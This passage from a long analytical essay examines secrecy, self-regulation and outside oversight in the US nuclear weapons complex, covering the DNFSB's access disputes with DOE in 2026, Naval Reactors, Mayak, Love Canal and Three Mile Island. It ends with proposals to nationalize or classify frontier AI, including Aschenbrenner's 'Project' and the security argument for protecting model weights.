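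New Mexico used these powers after an accident in February 2014. Staff at Los Alamos had packed a drum of waste with an organic cat litter that reacted with the chemicals inside. The drum burst in DOE's underground waste repository in New Mexico, contaminating workers and closing the repository for almost three years. The state proposed fines of about $54 million, and DOE settled by agreeing to pay for more than $70 million of projects in the state. The DNFSB has no comparable power. But the states' power under the 1992 Act covers only hazardous waste, including waste that is also radioactive, so a state cannot use it to fine DOE over purely radioactive waste or unsafe handling of a nuclear weapon.

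### The openness initiative and the call for a regulator

Hazel O'Leary, who succeeded Watkins in 1993, did more to reduce secrecy than any Energy Secretary before her. On 7 December that year she announced that the United States had carried out about 200 nuclear tests without telling the public. She also released the amount of weapons-grade plutonium that Hanford and Savannah River had made, about 89 tonnes in all. Officials had once withheld figures on Hanford's pollution partly because an enemy could use them to estimate how much plutonium it made.

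O'Leary also confirmed the plutonium injections of the 1940s, which the journalist Eileen Welsome had just described in the *Albuquerque Tribune*. The government's inquiry into human radiation experiments followed. But O'Leary had released information under her existing powers, and the law on Restricted Data stayed the same, so a later Secretary could choose to release less.

Her other important step was to ask whether DOE should go on regulating itself. In January 1995 she set up an advisory committee under John Ahearne, who had earlier led DOE's reactor safety advisers, and Gerard Scannell, a former head of the federal workplace safety agency. In December they recommended that outside regulators take over nearly all aspects of safety at DOE's nuclear sites. The committee thought the contamination and the cost of cleaning it up showed that self-regulation had failed. DOE's internal rules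 were also confusing and hard to enforce. The committee left open whether the nuclear regulator should be the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or a strengthened DNFSB.

O'Leary accepted the idea and proposed placing DOE's sites under Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversight over about ten years. The two agencies then ran trials at three facilities, including one at Savannah River. The commission's staff concluded that they could regulate these facilities without large costs or major changes to the buildings. DOE concluded that the benefits were doubtful and the costs uncertain, and by 1999, under Bill Richardson, it had dropped the plan. The DNFSB also opposed outside licensing, telling Congress in 1998 that the weapons sites did not need it.

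A licensing regulator would have had a harder job at old plutonium plants than at research laboratories. Many of the plants' buildings did not meet modern standards, so a regulator might have had to choose between waiving its own rules and stopping essential work. Secrecy was not the main obstacle. In 1997 the commission took over regulation of two former weapons plants in Ohio and Kentucky that still enriched uranium, even though the enrichment technology was classified.

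### A new agency after a spy scare

In March 1999 newspapers reported that China might have stolen the design of an American warhead from Los Alamos. The laboratory fired a scientist named Wen Ho Lee, and the government held him in solitary confinement for months but never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one of the 59 counts against him, for mishandling secret information, and the judge apologized for how the government had treated him.

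By then Congress had put the weapons laboratories and plants under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-independent agency inside DOE that began work in March 2000. It did so after a panel of presidential advisers under former senator Warren Rudman concluded that DOE was too dysfunctional to fix its own security. Under the new law, NNSA's staff took orders from its own managers and the Energy Secretary, but not from other DOE officials. So DOE's central safety office could inspect a weapons plant and give advice, but could not give orders to the people running it.

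Congress required NNSA to obey safety and environmental law and left the DNFSB in place. But its reorganization of the complex, meant to protect secrets, left DOE's internal safety staff with less influence over production. Congress also ordered officials to recheck millions of pages of historical records for Restricted Data before the public could see them, which slowed the releases O'Leary had begun.

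### The 2018 order and the response of Congress

By the late 2010s, the DNFSB's members were quarrelling and staff morale was very low. In 2017 its chairman, Sean Sullivan, proposed abolishing it. Two outside reviews in 2018 traced much of the board's trouble to the members' bad relations with one another.

In May 2018 DOE issued an order that required contractors to get its approval before giving the board information and allowed DOE to withhold documents it had not yet acted on. The order also limited the board's role to protecting people outside the site fence, which would have ended its oversight of many facilities where an accident would mostly harm workers. DOE officials defended the order at a public hearing that August. ExchangeMonitor's *Nuke Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at DOE Weapons Sites* (2018) reports that they did not convince the board that it would keep its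 access.

Congress sided with the board in a December 2019 law, which confirmed that the board's job includes worker safety and that the board decides what information it needs. The Secretary can still refuse requests, but only on narrow grounds concerning clearances and job duties. The board must also tell Congress twice a year about any request the Secretary refuses. DOE revised its order in 2020, and in 2022 the two agencies signed an agreement on how access would work, as Congress had directed. ExchangeMonitor's *DOE green-lighted DNFSB access to nuclear sites in first half of 2022* (2022) reported no refusals in 2021 or the first half of 2022.

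### A board with one member

The same 2019 law later helped to empty the board. Members had often stayed on after their terms ended, and Congress now allowed this only where it would preserve a quorum of three. It made the change partly to remove members who could not work together. But new members take a long time to arrive. The last two each waited more than a year after nomination to be confirmed, and a five-year term starts running even while the seat is vacant.

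The board has not been full since 2017. It first lost its quorum in October 2023, under President Biden, and regained it the following July. On 31 January 2025 its chair, Joyce Connery, retired, leaving two members, and the board notified Congress that it had lost its quorum again (DNFSB, 2025). Thomas Summers's term ended that October, and because there was no quorum to preserve by staying, he had to leave on the 18th. The only remaining member was Patricia Lee, a scientist who had joined in 2024.

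Before he left, Summers delegated some of the board's powers to senior staff (DNFSB, *Acting Chairman Thomas A. Summers Concludes Tenure*, 2025), so the board lost only some of its powers.

| Power | Position in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Formal recommendations, which the Secretary must answer in public | Lapsed |
| Public hearings | Lapsed |
| Letters that require a report or briefing from DOE | Continue under delegated authority, but DOE has missed several deadlines |
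| Inspections, and weekly and monthly public reports | Continue |
| Access to facilities, people and information | Continues in law, but DOE disputes how far it extends |
| Reports to Congress on refused access | Continue |

The board had lost its power to make recommendations by the end of January 2026 at the latest, when it had gone a year without a quorum. Its last recommendation, in January 2024, was about the transport of radioactive material around Los Alamos, where site managers had not analysed some possible accidents, such as a truck going over a cliff.

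Shortly before the government shutdown that began in October 2025, the White House told Malone's newspaper that it was interviewing candidates for the board. At the end of April 2026, DNFSB's *Press Releases* still listed no new member. Lee alone signed the board's July report to Congress. In August, *DOE Again Denies Access to DNFSB at Nuclear Weapons Facilities*, a post by the campaign group Concerned Citizens for Nuclear Safety, still counted one member. Lee's term ends in about 2027.

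DOE officials told GAO that the state of the board did not affect their day-to-day dealings with it. But by April 2026, some career officials at DOE were citing the board's lack of a quorum as a reason not to answer its requests. DNFSB (2026) replied in a letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright that DOE's legal duty to cooperate does not depend on how many members the board has.

### Refusals in 2026

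For most of the board's history, DOE and its contractors gave it what it asked for. DNFSB (2025) reported no refusals for the first half of 2025. From that October, the board's staff noticed that more and more of their requests to NNSA sites were going unanswered. In early 2026, NNSA began to withdraw access it had allowed for years, sometimes without telling the board.

On 10 March two senior DOE officials sent field staff a memo on how to deal with the board. They asserted that the Secretary could refuse access to anything outside the board's jurisdiction, and that DOE could decide for itself where the jurisdiction ended. In July DNFSB (2026) reported to Congress that DOE had explicitly refused eight requests in six months and left others unanswered. It called these the most significant access problems in its history. Among the matters in dispute were the following:

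- NNSA's Nevada office stopped sending the board its regular safety and operations reports in January. It resumed in March but blacked out whatever it thought did not concern defence nuclear facilities.
- At Y-12 in Oak Ridge, NNSA withdrew a weekly report because it contained "deliberative or pre-decisional" information.
- At Pantex, NNSA stopped helping with a review of electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives, while it considered whether the review was within the board's jurisdiction. A stray current from a faulty tester could be very dangerous.
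- NNSA permanently exempted two Pantex facilities from the rules on analysing and controlling possible accidents. It refused to give the board the technical reviews behind the decision because they were "intended strictly for internal purposes".

The exemptions are from the same body of rules that the board had spent nearly six years getting Pantex to follow. They may be justified. For example, a building that only stores weapons might need less analysis than one where workers dismantle them. But the board cannot judge the reasons for the exemptions without seeing the reviews.

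In these four cases DOE invoked jurisdiction and the privacy of internal deliberations. It did not rely on classification, which would have been a weak argument because the board's staff have clearances. The privacy argument has some merit, because officials may write less frankly if an outside body reads their drafts. But it does little to justify withholding a technical review after the decision, and Congress had already dealt with much the same argument after the 2018 order.

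DOE's argument about jurisdiction is a bit stronger. Much of the work at the Nevada site has nothing to do with defence nuclear facilities, and Congress did not ask the board to oversee that work. NNSA made this argument when it excluded the board's staff from meetings about future building work, saying they mostly concerned other facilities. But the law entitles the board to whatever information it considers necessary. If DOE first removes everything it regards as irrelevant, the board has to trust the department it is supposed to check to decide what is relevant.

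DOE can say in its defence that it supplied more than 3,000 documents in response to 181 requests and held 12 meetings or briefings with the board, according to its annual report to Congress, published in May 2026. Those figures cover the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, just before the trouble began, so they do not contradict the board's complaints. In the same report, Wright accurately describes DOE's legal position as "regulator and owner" of the facilities, an arrangement that the 1995 committee wanted to end.

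By July, Wright had not answered the board's April letter. The board still could not get full access to the Nevada site on 23 November, when the Nevada Independent covered the dispute in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026).

### More production, fewer federal staff

The dispute comes as DOE is trying to make more weapons parts. Congress wants Los Alamos to produce 30 plutonium pits a year by 2030. Pits are the cores of nuclear weapons, and Rocky Flats used to make them. In October 2025 the board published a review of the Los Alamos building where pits are made. According to Shetty's summary in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (2025), DOE was giving new production capacity priority over safety improvements, and had delayed work on glove boxes and post-earthquake fire protection. The building's safety case also relied on some assumptions that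 nobody could verify.

DOE has lost many of the federal employees who supervise its contractors. *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff* (Cary, 2026) reports a 2026 GAO finding that the number of federal employees at Hanford fell from 305 to 209 during fiscal year 2025. That is a 31% loss, so the 37% in the title must have some other basis or be a mistake. Most of these employees left under the Trump administration's deferred resignation programme. The losses included 29 engineers and scientists whom GAO considered critical to the site's mission.

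Cary reports that 46% of the federal posts at Hanford were vacant. The remaining staff oversee a site where about 13,000 people work, most of them for contractors and subcontractors. Across DOE's clean-up sites, GAO identified 59 vacancies of high concern because the posts were important for safety. DOE officials worried that overworked employees would burn out. They told GAO that no work had stopped because of the vacancies, and DOE had moved some tasks to contractors.

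The weapons side of the department has shrunk too. According to Defense Daily (2026), a GAO report of 15 October 2026 found that NNSA's federal workforce had fallen from 1,991 to 1,755 in a little over a year. This drop of nearly 12% came while the agency's workload was the highest since the Cold War. The National Research Council warned in 1987 that DOE did not have enough engineers to know when its contractors were wrong. If DOE replaces federal supervisors with contractor staff, it will have the same problem again.

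None of this proves that the sites have become more dangerous. Allison Bawden, a GAO director, told Malone in October 2025 that GAO had seen no evidence of declining safety since the board lost its quorum, but she said this before most of the refusals. Serious nuclear accidents are also so rare that a year or two without one is weak evidence of safety, and inspectors are supposed to find the problems that precede accidents.

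### Reactor rules that DOE did not publish

DOE kept another set of safety changes from the public in 2025, this time for civilian reactors. President Trump had ordered the department to approve at least three experimental commercial reactors, aiming to have them running by 4 July 2026. DOE set up a pilot programme to approve the companies' designs itself instead of sending them to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for licences. To do this, it extended to private designs the power it has kept since the 1974 reform to regulate its own reactors.

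DOE regulates these reactors partly through internal directives called orders. It must publish proposed changes to federal regulations and invite comments, but it can change an order without doing either. It had always put the finished orders in a public database. On 28 January 2026, NPR revealed that DOE had rewritten more than a dozen orders and shared them with the reactor companies but not with the public (Brumfiel 2026, *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*).

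Brumfiel compared the old and new texts and found that DOE had cut more than 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total. It had replaced seven security directives totaling over 500 pages with one of 23 pages, and dropped the requirement that a named engineer take responsibility for each critical safety system. It had also replaced a ban on discharging radioactive material into public sewers, which had some exceptions, with wording that such discharges "should be avoided".

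DOE had also removed the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). ALARA requires operators to reduce doses below the legal limit wherever that is reasonable. Without it, companies could build thinner shielding and let people work longer shifts near radiation.

DOE told NPR in December that it was committed to "the highest standards of safety". Wright approved the end of ALARA in a January memo, arguing that this would reduce costs and fit the available scientific evidence. Kathryn Huff, who ran DOE's nuclear energy office under Biden, told Brumfiel that many people in the industry find ALARA too burdensome and that it is worth reconsidering. But she objected to the secrecy and asked why the public could not see rules that DOE had already given to companies.

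The rules can't have been classified, because DOE handed them out so freely. It withheld them from the public until a month after NPR's story, for no apparent security reason. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also wants to abandon ALARA, but it had to publish its proposal, which it did on 15 July 2026. By September, before the new radiation rule had taken effect, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) had written to the commission asking for the reasoning behind this and its other changes.

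The weapons sites have had less warning of changes that affect them. The DNFSB had asked for Wright's ALARA memo by 6 January, because DOE planned to remove the ALARA principle from all its rules, including the one that protects workers at weapons plants. By the end of April the board had received neither the memo nor the draft of the new rule. On 13 August DOE announced that it had revised 46 directives for its laboratories and production plants and cancelled four more, under a programme called Project Velocity. DOE described this as a move from checking procedures to judging contractors by their performance.

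In November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter asking DOE's acting inspector general to investigate the programme. Its signatories were concerned that DOE had weakened protections for workers and ended standardized reporting of injuries and incidents. They also wanted to know whether contractors had written any of the new rules.

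## How far secrecy caused the failures

In October 1989 Energy Secretary James Watkins told a Senate committee that the weapons sites' waste problems came from "a 40-year culture cloaked in secrecy" and dedicated to production. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Complex Cleanup* (1991), a study for Congress, quoted him but gave a slightly different diagnosis. It listed four causes:

- manufacturing processes that inevitably produced waste
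- an urgency about production that led to neglect of health and the environment
- ignorance of the consequences of contamination, and lack of attention to them
- decades of self-regulation "without independent oversight or meaningful public scrutiny"

Classification is not on this list, though it helps to explain why the public could not scrutinize the sites. The study mainly proposed changing who regulates. One of its chief recommendations was to take regulation of nuclear waste away from DOE (Los Angeles Times, 1991).

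### What each explanation implies

Two other possible causes are how DOE paid its contractors and DOE's exemption from ordinary law. Each explanation has implications that we can check at the weapons sites or elsewhere.

| Explanation | What to expect if it mattered most |
| --- | --- |
| Classification | Secret programmes are less safe than open ones doing similar work |
| Self-regulation | Operators that police themselves do badly, whether or not their work is secret |
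| Production pressure | Safety is worst when demand is most urgent, and improves when demand eases |
| Contractor incentives | Companies with bonuses for output run worse plants than companies without them |
| Legal immunity | Conduct improves once states and courts can enforce the law |
| Waste practices of the period | Private companies of the time contaminated their surroundings in much the same way |

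Contractor incentives can't explain the iodine releases at Hanford, because most of the iodine went up the stacks while DuPont ran the site for a fee of one dollar. They are a better explanation at Rocky Flats, where Rockwell earned large bonuses. But after Watkins reformed the bonuses, GAO's *Managing the Environmental Cleanup of DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex* (April 1991) still criticized the department's supervision of relatively simple cleanup work.

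Production pressure is a good explanation for the iodine releases, since Hanford cut them sharply after the war without becoming more open or acquiring an outside regulator. It is a weaker explanation for the leaking tanks, because President Johnson began closing plutonium reactors in 1964, nine years before tank T-106 leaked.

The evidence on legal immunity is mixed. DOE resisted RCRA for years after it lost the Oak Ridge case in 1984, but it would probably not have signed the Hanford clean-up agreement if it had won. Secrecy also helped preserve the immunity. High Country News' *Workers need protection* attributes DOE's exemption from the federal workplace safety agency to the "historic autonomy and secrecy" of its atomic mission. If that is right, some of the harm from secrecy was indirect, because it gave Congress a reason to keep ordinary inspectors out.

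### The Navy's reactors

The US Navy's reactor programme, usually called Naval Reactors, is evidence that secrecy and self-regulation are not enough to make nuclear work dangerous. A joint office of the Navy and DOE, it classifies much of its technology and sets and enforces its own safety standards, and the DNFSB has no authority over it. By its own account, it has never had a reactor accident. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) counted 97 reactors in operation and more than 7,600 reactor-years of experience, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.

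Admiral Hyman Rickover founded the programme in 1948 and led it for 34 years. NASA (2003) is one of the most detailed public descriptions of how the programme works. It is a comparison of safety practices that NASA made with the Navy around the time of the *Columbia* shuttle disaster. An official from Naval Reactors co-signed the descriptive part, so it is not an independent audit.

The programme has unified technical authority, meaning that a single office is responsible for every naval reactor from design to disposal. Its director, a four-star admiral, serves for eight years. In 2003, about 300 of the roughly 380 people at its headquarters were engineers, and even the head of public communications had technical training. DOE had far too few specialists at Rocky Flats to check Rockwell's work in the same way.

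Engineers at headquarters spend six months at a reactor school, and ships' crews train for more than a year before they qualify. The programme also teaches lessons from disasters elsewhere. By May 2003 it had held a seminar on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* 143 times, for more than 5,000 of its staff.

An engineer who wants to change a design or procedure circulates a draft letter to every section the change would affect and sends a pink copy to the director. Anyone who cannot agree to the change writes a dissent, and the director decides. The heads of the laboratories and field offices also speak privately with the director at least once every two weeks, so the director has several ways to learn of problems. At Savannah River, by contrast, reports of reactor incidents could stop at the local office.

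Crews of ships and training reactors must report any departure from normal operation, including mistakes in training and paperwork. Headquarters reviews each report and sends it to other parts of the programme. Staff can then look into minor events before anything serious happens, and crews can learn from one another. The main contractors receive a fixed fee with no bonus, so they don't lose money by reporting a problem.

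Naval Reactors also lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its advisory committee review the classified safety analyses for new designs. In one case, the commission's concern about how much radiation a training reactor might release in an accident led Naval Reactors to order modifications. But the commission does these reviews at the programme's request and cannot withhold a licence. In 1986, GAO had to recommend a comparable outside review for DOE's most hazardous facilities, and it closed the recommendation only after the DNFSB began work.

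NASA's team suggested that NASA strengthen its independent safety groups. It did not conclude that an organization can safely rely on its own people to police themselves. The Navy's method depends on having enough expert engineers at every level, a workforce that takes decades to build up.

### How much outsiders can verify

In 1989 Representative Mike Synar asked for an investigation of Naval Reactors after people alleged unsafe conditions at its Knolls laboratory in New York. GAO sent staff who could read classified documents, including a nuclear engineer who studied the reactor designs (GAO 1991). The auditors took their own air samples and wrote to more than 4,000 employees of Knolls and its subcontractors, inviting them to get in touch outside working hours.

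GAO reviewed more than 1,700 of about 12,000 incident reports from the Naval Reactors programme's land-based training reactors and found no accident that had damaged fuel. It also found no evidence that any worker had exceeded the federal radiation limit since 1967. Some documents had the wrong classification, but GAO found no sign that the programme was using secrecy to hide problems. GAO had testified to Congress many times about failures at the Department of Energy (DOE), but this time it called Naval Reactors "a positive program in DOE" (GAO 1991).

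This is good evidence, but it is old and covers laboratories and training reactors, not ships at sea. The auditors also found contamination from past waste handling and thought that classification had added to public mistrust. GAO (1980) had earlier looked into 17 allegations by two former instructors at a Naval Reactors training reactor in Connecticut, including claims of leaking valves and asbestos exposure.

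Most of what the public can read today about the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program comes from the programme itself. *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, a review of its classification rules, notes that the programme releases extensive information on safety and the environment, and Naval Reactors' *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (2026) is a recent example. The programme claims that its annual environmental reports prove it has had no adverse effect on health or the environment, but an operator's own figures can't prove that. Outsiders can test harbour water and mud for radioactivity, as EPA has done at several naval ports, but they cannot inspect a reactor at sea.

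The Navy's clean accident record also doesn't show, on its own, that naval reactors are safer than publicly licensed ones. US commercial reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years and have had one large meltdown, at Three Mile Island. If naval reactors melted down at the same rate, the Navy would still have about a one in five chance of getting through 7,600 reactor-years without a meltdown. The dose records and the handling of small incidents are more informative because they provide far more data.

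Another complication is the submarine *Thresher*, which sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Navy investigators thought that a pipe had probably burst and that the flooding had led to an automatic reactor shutdown, leaving the crew without enough power to surface. The reactor probably shut down as designed, so the sinking doesn't count as a reactor accident. The Navy began releasing most of the inquiry's records only after a retired submarine captain sued and a judge ordered their release in 2020.

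In March 2006 a plant in Erwin, Tennessee, that made fuel for the Navy spilled about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution, which could have started a chain reaction. The plant was private and licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so an outside regulator learned about the spill promptly and ordered changes. But the commission was withholding documents about the plant from the public under a policy it had agreed with Naval Reactors, and the neighbours didn't find out until 13 months later. An outside regulator can therefore offset some of the effects of secrecy on safety without making the work any more public.

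Some of the Navy's advantage comes from the nature of its task. Its fuel stays sealed, while Hanford dissolved fuel in acid. Naval crews live a short walk from their reactors, so a leak would harm the people in charge first. The Navy also needs permission to visit foreign ports, which it could lose after a serious accident.

These differences do not explain everything. The US Army had a small-reactor programme in the same period, under the same AEC, and its SL-1 reactor in Idaho killed three operators in January 1961 when somebody pulled a control rod out too far. The Soviet Navy's reactors were secret too, and its crews lived next to them. A coolant leak on the submarine K-19 in 1961 killed eight men within weeks, and ten people died when a reactor exploded during refuelling at Chazhma Bay in 1985. The American and Soviet navies both kept their reactors secret, so secrecy can't explain the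 difference in their safety records. Better American engineering and training probably explain much of it.

### Mayak

The Soviet Union's first plutonium plant, now called Mayak, opened in the southern Urals in 1948. Its closed town did not appear on public maps. From 1949 the plant poured liquid waste into the Techa, a small river that villagers drank from. Later studies found more leukaemia and other cancers among the villagers who had received higher doses. This evidence of harm is much clearer than any found downwind of Hanford.

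On 29 September 1957 a waste tank at the plant exploded. Its cooling system had failed, and the waste had dried out and heated up until the salts in it detonated. The explosion released about 20 million curies of radioactivity. Most of it fell close to the tank, but about 2 million curies drifted over the countryside. This fallout included strontium-90, which takes 29 years to lose half its radioactivity. Over the next two years the authorities evacuated more than 10,000 people without telling them the real reason.

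Outsiders took a long time to learn about the explosion. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, mentioned it in *New Scientist* in 1976, and the head of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed the story as rubbish. The CIA had received reports of it years earlier but had not published them. The Soviet government acknowledged the explosion in 1989.

Mayak was more secret than Hanford and did more harm, as we would expect if secrecy caused harm. But Mayak also used prisoners as construction workers and had to meet Stalin's deadline for a bomb, and the people living nearby had no independent courts or newspapers. Any of these could have made the plant more dangerous. Secrecy itself most clearly made things worse after the explosion, when even the nearest villagers stayed on contaminated land for a week or more, and officials could not properly warn others about their food without saying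 why.

### Love Canal and Three Mile Island

Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical company buried about 21,000 tons of chemical waste in an abandoned canal in Niagara Falls, New York. It then sold the land to the local school board for one dollar. The deed included a warning about the chemicals. The board built a school there, and developers built houses next to it. Chemicals seeped into basements and yards. Reporters and residents drew attention to the problem in the 1970s, and in August 1978 the state declared a health emergency. Officials eventually moved several hundred families out.

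Hooker's dump was not classified. The company had no weapons programme to protect, and dumping of this kind was common and largely legal. Still, 25 years passed between the last burial and the emergency. Hooker learned in 1958 that exposed waste had burned some children but did not warn the neighbourhood. The company could therefore withhold information for about as long as some of the weapons plants did, without the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rules.

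This supports the view that the weapons plants were partly typical of their time. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that private industry had struggled with many of the same waste problems since Congress passed the hazardous waste laws of the 1970s and 1980s. But the weapons sites differed in scale, and DOE kept resisting those laws after private companies had to obey them. The leaking drums of 1958 are therefore easier to excuse as ordinary practice than Rockwell's pondcrete in 1988.

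Three Mile Island, a power station in Pennsylvania, had an outside regulator, and its safety documents were public. In March 1979 a relief valve in one of its reactors stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Very little radioactivity left the building.

The industry could have prevented the Three Mile Island accident using information it already had. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also reduced the emergency water too soon. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, urged his company to send clearer instructions to its customers, but the warning had not reached the Three Mile Island operators before the accident. The plant's owner later admitted in court to falsifying leak measurements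 in the months before the accident. So public regulation did not guarantee honest reporting or ensure that people learned from a near miss.

But openness did make the response to Three Mile Island faster. The public knew about the accident the same day. A presidential commission published its findings in seven months, and the power companies set up a body to inspect one another's plants before the end of the year. By contrast, the public didn't learn about the dangerous reactor restart at Savannah River in January 1960 until 28 years later.

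### Whether a secret organization can learn

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, made the best-known argument that organizations like these learn badly from their mistakes in *The limits of safety*. He searched formerly classified archives for close calls with US nuclear weapons. In one case, during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing a fence. The resulting sabotage alarm set off the wrong signal at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters, believing that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway.

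Sagan used cases like this to test two theories of accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after Three Mile Island. He argued that some accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that one failure quickly leads to others. High-reliability theory is more optimistic. Researchers at Berkeley had studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, and concluded that some organizations do dangerous work with remarkably few accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019), a blog post comparing the two theories, lists the features they credited, including backup channels of communication, authority for the people closest to a danger, constant training, and learning from near misses.

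Sagan sided mostly with Perrow. He argued in a conference paper, *Limits of safety*, that the members of an organization have "parochial interests" that constrain learning. The people who write up a near miss are often those it would embarrass, and in a classified programme hardly anyone else can check their account. Sagan found that confusion, political manoeuvring and even cover-ups had limited the lessons people drew. He studied bombers, missiles and warning systems rather than plutonium plants, but his argument fits the forgotten reactor incidents at Savannah River.

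An advocate of high-reliability theory can reply that nothing on the list requires publicity, since a crew can report its mistakes to other cleared crews, as the Navy's do. This is a good reply, but only a limited defense of secrecy. Todd La Porte, one of the theory's founders, thought that well-informed outside watchers helped to keep such organizations reliable. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argued that the theory's findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) pointed out that reliability is not the same as safety, since an accident can happen while every part works as intended. This may have happened with the *Thresher*'s reactor.

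How well an organization learns seems to depend most on how widely it shares information internally. Naval Reactors keeps secrets from the public but circulates reports of mistakes among its own people. The Manhattan Project's compartmentalization, which the AEC partly continued, probably hindered learning more than classification did.

### Whether secrecy started the failures or prolonged them

The table compares the main cases.

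| Case | Classified or officially withheld | Outside regulator at the time | Outcome | When the public found out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US weapons plants | Much of it | None for most of the period | Widespread contamination | Up to about 40 years later |
| US naval reactors | Much of it | None, but some invited reviews | No known reactor accident | Not applicable |
| Mayak explosion | Yes | None | More than 10,000 people moved | 19 years later abroad, 32 years later officially |
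| Love Canal | No | None | Several hundred families moved | About 25 years after the dumping ended |
| Three Mile Island | No | Yes | Partial meltdown, small release | The same day |
| Erwin spill | Yes | Yes | No known injuries | 13 months later |

Official secrecy is only weakly associated with the outcomes and more closely with the delays, though Love Canal is an exception. The history of the weapons plants fits this pattern. Insiders knew about the iodine, the leaking drums and the lost mercury, and could have acted without telling anyone outside. Production targets, cost and, in some cases, ignorance of the harm kept them from acting.

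Secrecy does seem to have started two of the failures. Compartmentalization helped create the uranium hazard at Oak Ridge during the war, and officials could hardly have carried out the Green Run if the people downwind had known about it.

Hiding a failure can also add to the harm. If Tennessee had known about the Oak Ridge mercury in the 1950s, it could have warned pregnant women not to eat the fish. Secrecy may have affected managers' decisions from the beginning, because a manager who expects nobody to find out has less reason to spend money on filters or better tanks. The AEC's worries about lawsuits suggest that officials understood this, but nobody can measure how much secrecy changed their behaviour.

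Self-regulation and production pressure are the most likely reasons most of the failures began, and secrecy is the most likely reason so many of them lasted so long. The Navy's record suggests that self-regulation is most dangerous when the regulator, like DOE, is also responsible for production and has too few engineers to challenge its contractors.

This is a judgement that we can't prove from six cases. There are as many suspected causes as cases, and several causes usually occurred together, so we can't say what share of the harm each one caused. The cases are also famous ones. Secret plants that ran well attract little attention, and accidents that nobody has disclosed are missing entirely.

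A better test would be a case in which only the regulator changed. The closest example is from 1997, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation of the enrichment plants in Ohio and Kentucky. But the government sold the company that ran the plants to private investors the following year, so the regulator was not the only thing that changed.

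## Proposals to nationalize or classify frontier AI, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, people with very different politics have proposed that the US government build frontier AI, take over the companies that build it, or bring their work under national security rules. These proposals involve ownership, classification and regulation, which are separate matters, though supporters and critics often call all of the proposals "nationalization" or a "Manhattan Project for AI". Ownership determines who controls a company and receives its profits, classification determines who may know what the company has learned, and regulation determines who can stop it from doing something dangerous. A government could buy an AI company and still publish all its safety tests, or classify the tests without buying the company.

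### Aschenbrenner's Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling future AI systems, made the idea famous in June 2024 with *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. He expected companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does intellectual work at least as well as people, by around 2027. He expected superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, to follow soon after. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, replied that the assumptions behind this schedule needed more scrutiny.

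In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The government would not have to own the labs, which might form a joint venture with it and cloud companies, or work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. The labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He considered the Project unusually private for such a powerful weapon, because private companies help make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one.

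He argued for government control because superintelligence would be a decisive weapon that no chief executive should command alone. He also argued that competing labs would find it hard to slow down, whereas a single project could use part of its lead over China to work on safety. He doubted that ordinary regulation could keep up when the situation might change every week. For example, someone might learn from intelligence reports that China had stolen the current model while deciding whether ambiguous safety tests justified delaying the next training run by three months.

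In Aschenbrenner's plan, the people who judge safety are also trying to win the race. He relied on Congress, the courts and constitutional norms to restrain them. He suggested that the Senate confirm the Project's main officials, because Congress had not known about the Manhattan Project. He admitted that he was not confident a government project would be competent. The public would see little of the work, at least until the immediate danger had passed and companies could pursue civilian uses.

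No such project existed by December 2026, although Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed. The leading labs are still private companies that compete with one another. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that his prediction could help bring about the dangerous race he describes, because governments that hear AI described as a matter of national survival will treat it as one. Aschenbrenner says his main claim is descriptive, but he also calls the Project the only sane option, so it is fair to judge that claim as a recommendation.

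### The security argument for secrecy

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the file has the model, without paying for the research or computing power that went into it. A thief could also remove the developer's safeguards. Aschenbrenner worried at least as much about algorithmic secrets, the methods that labs use to train better models. He estimated that knowing these could help a rival as much as having 10 to 100 times as much computing power, and a researcher could pass some of them on in a short conversation.

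He thought that in 2024 thousands of people at the labs had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks. Only a few dozen needed the full details of any one breakthrough, so he believed labs could keep those details secret. He thought private companies could stop ordinary industrial spies but would need the government's help against a determined effort by China, because a government could vet employees intensively, imprison leakers, and guard data centres like military bases. He also linked security to safety. With a lead of one or two years, the United States would have time to be careful, but theft might cut that lead to a month or two.

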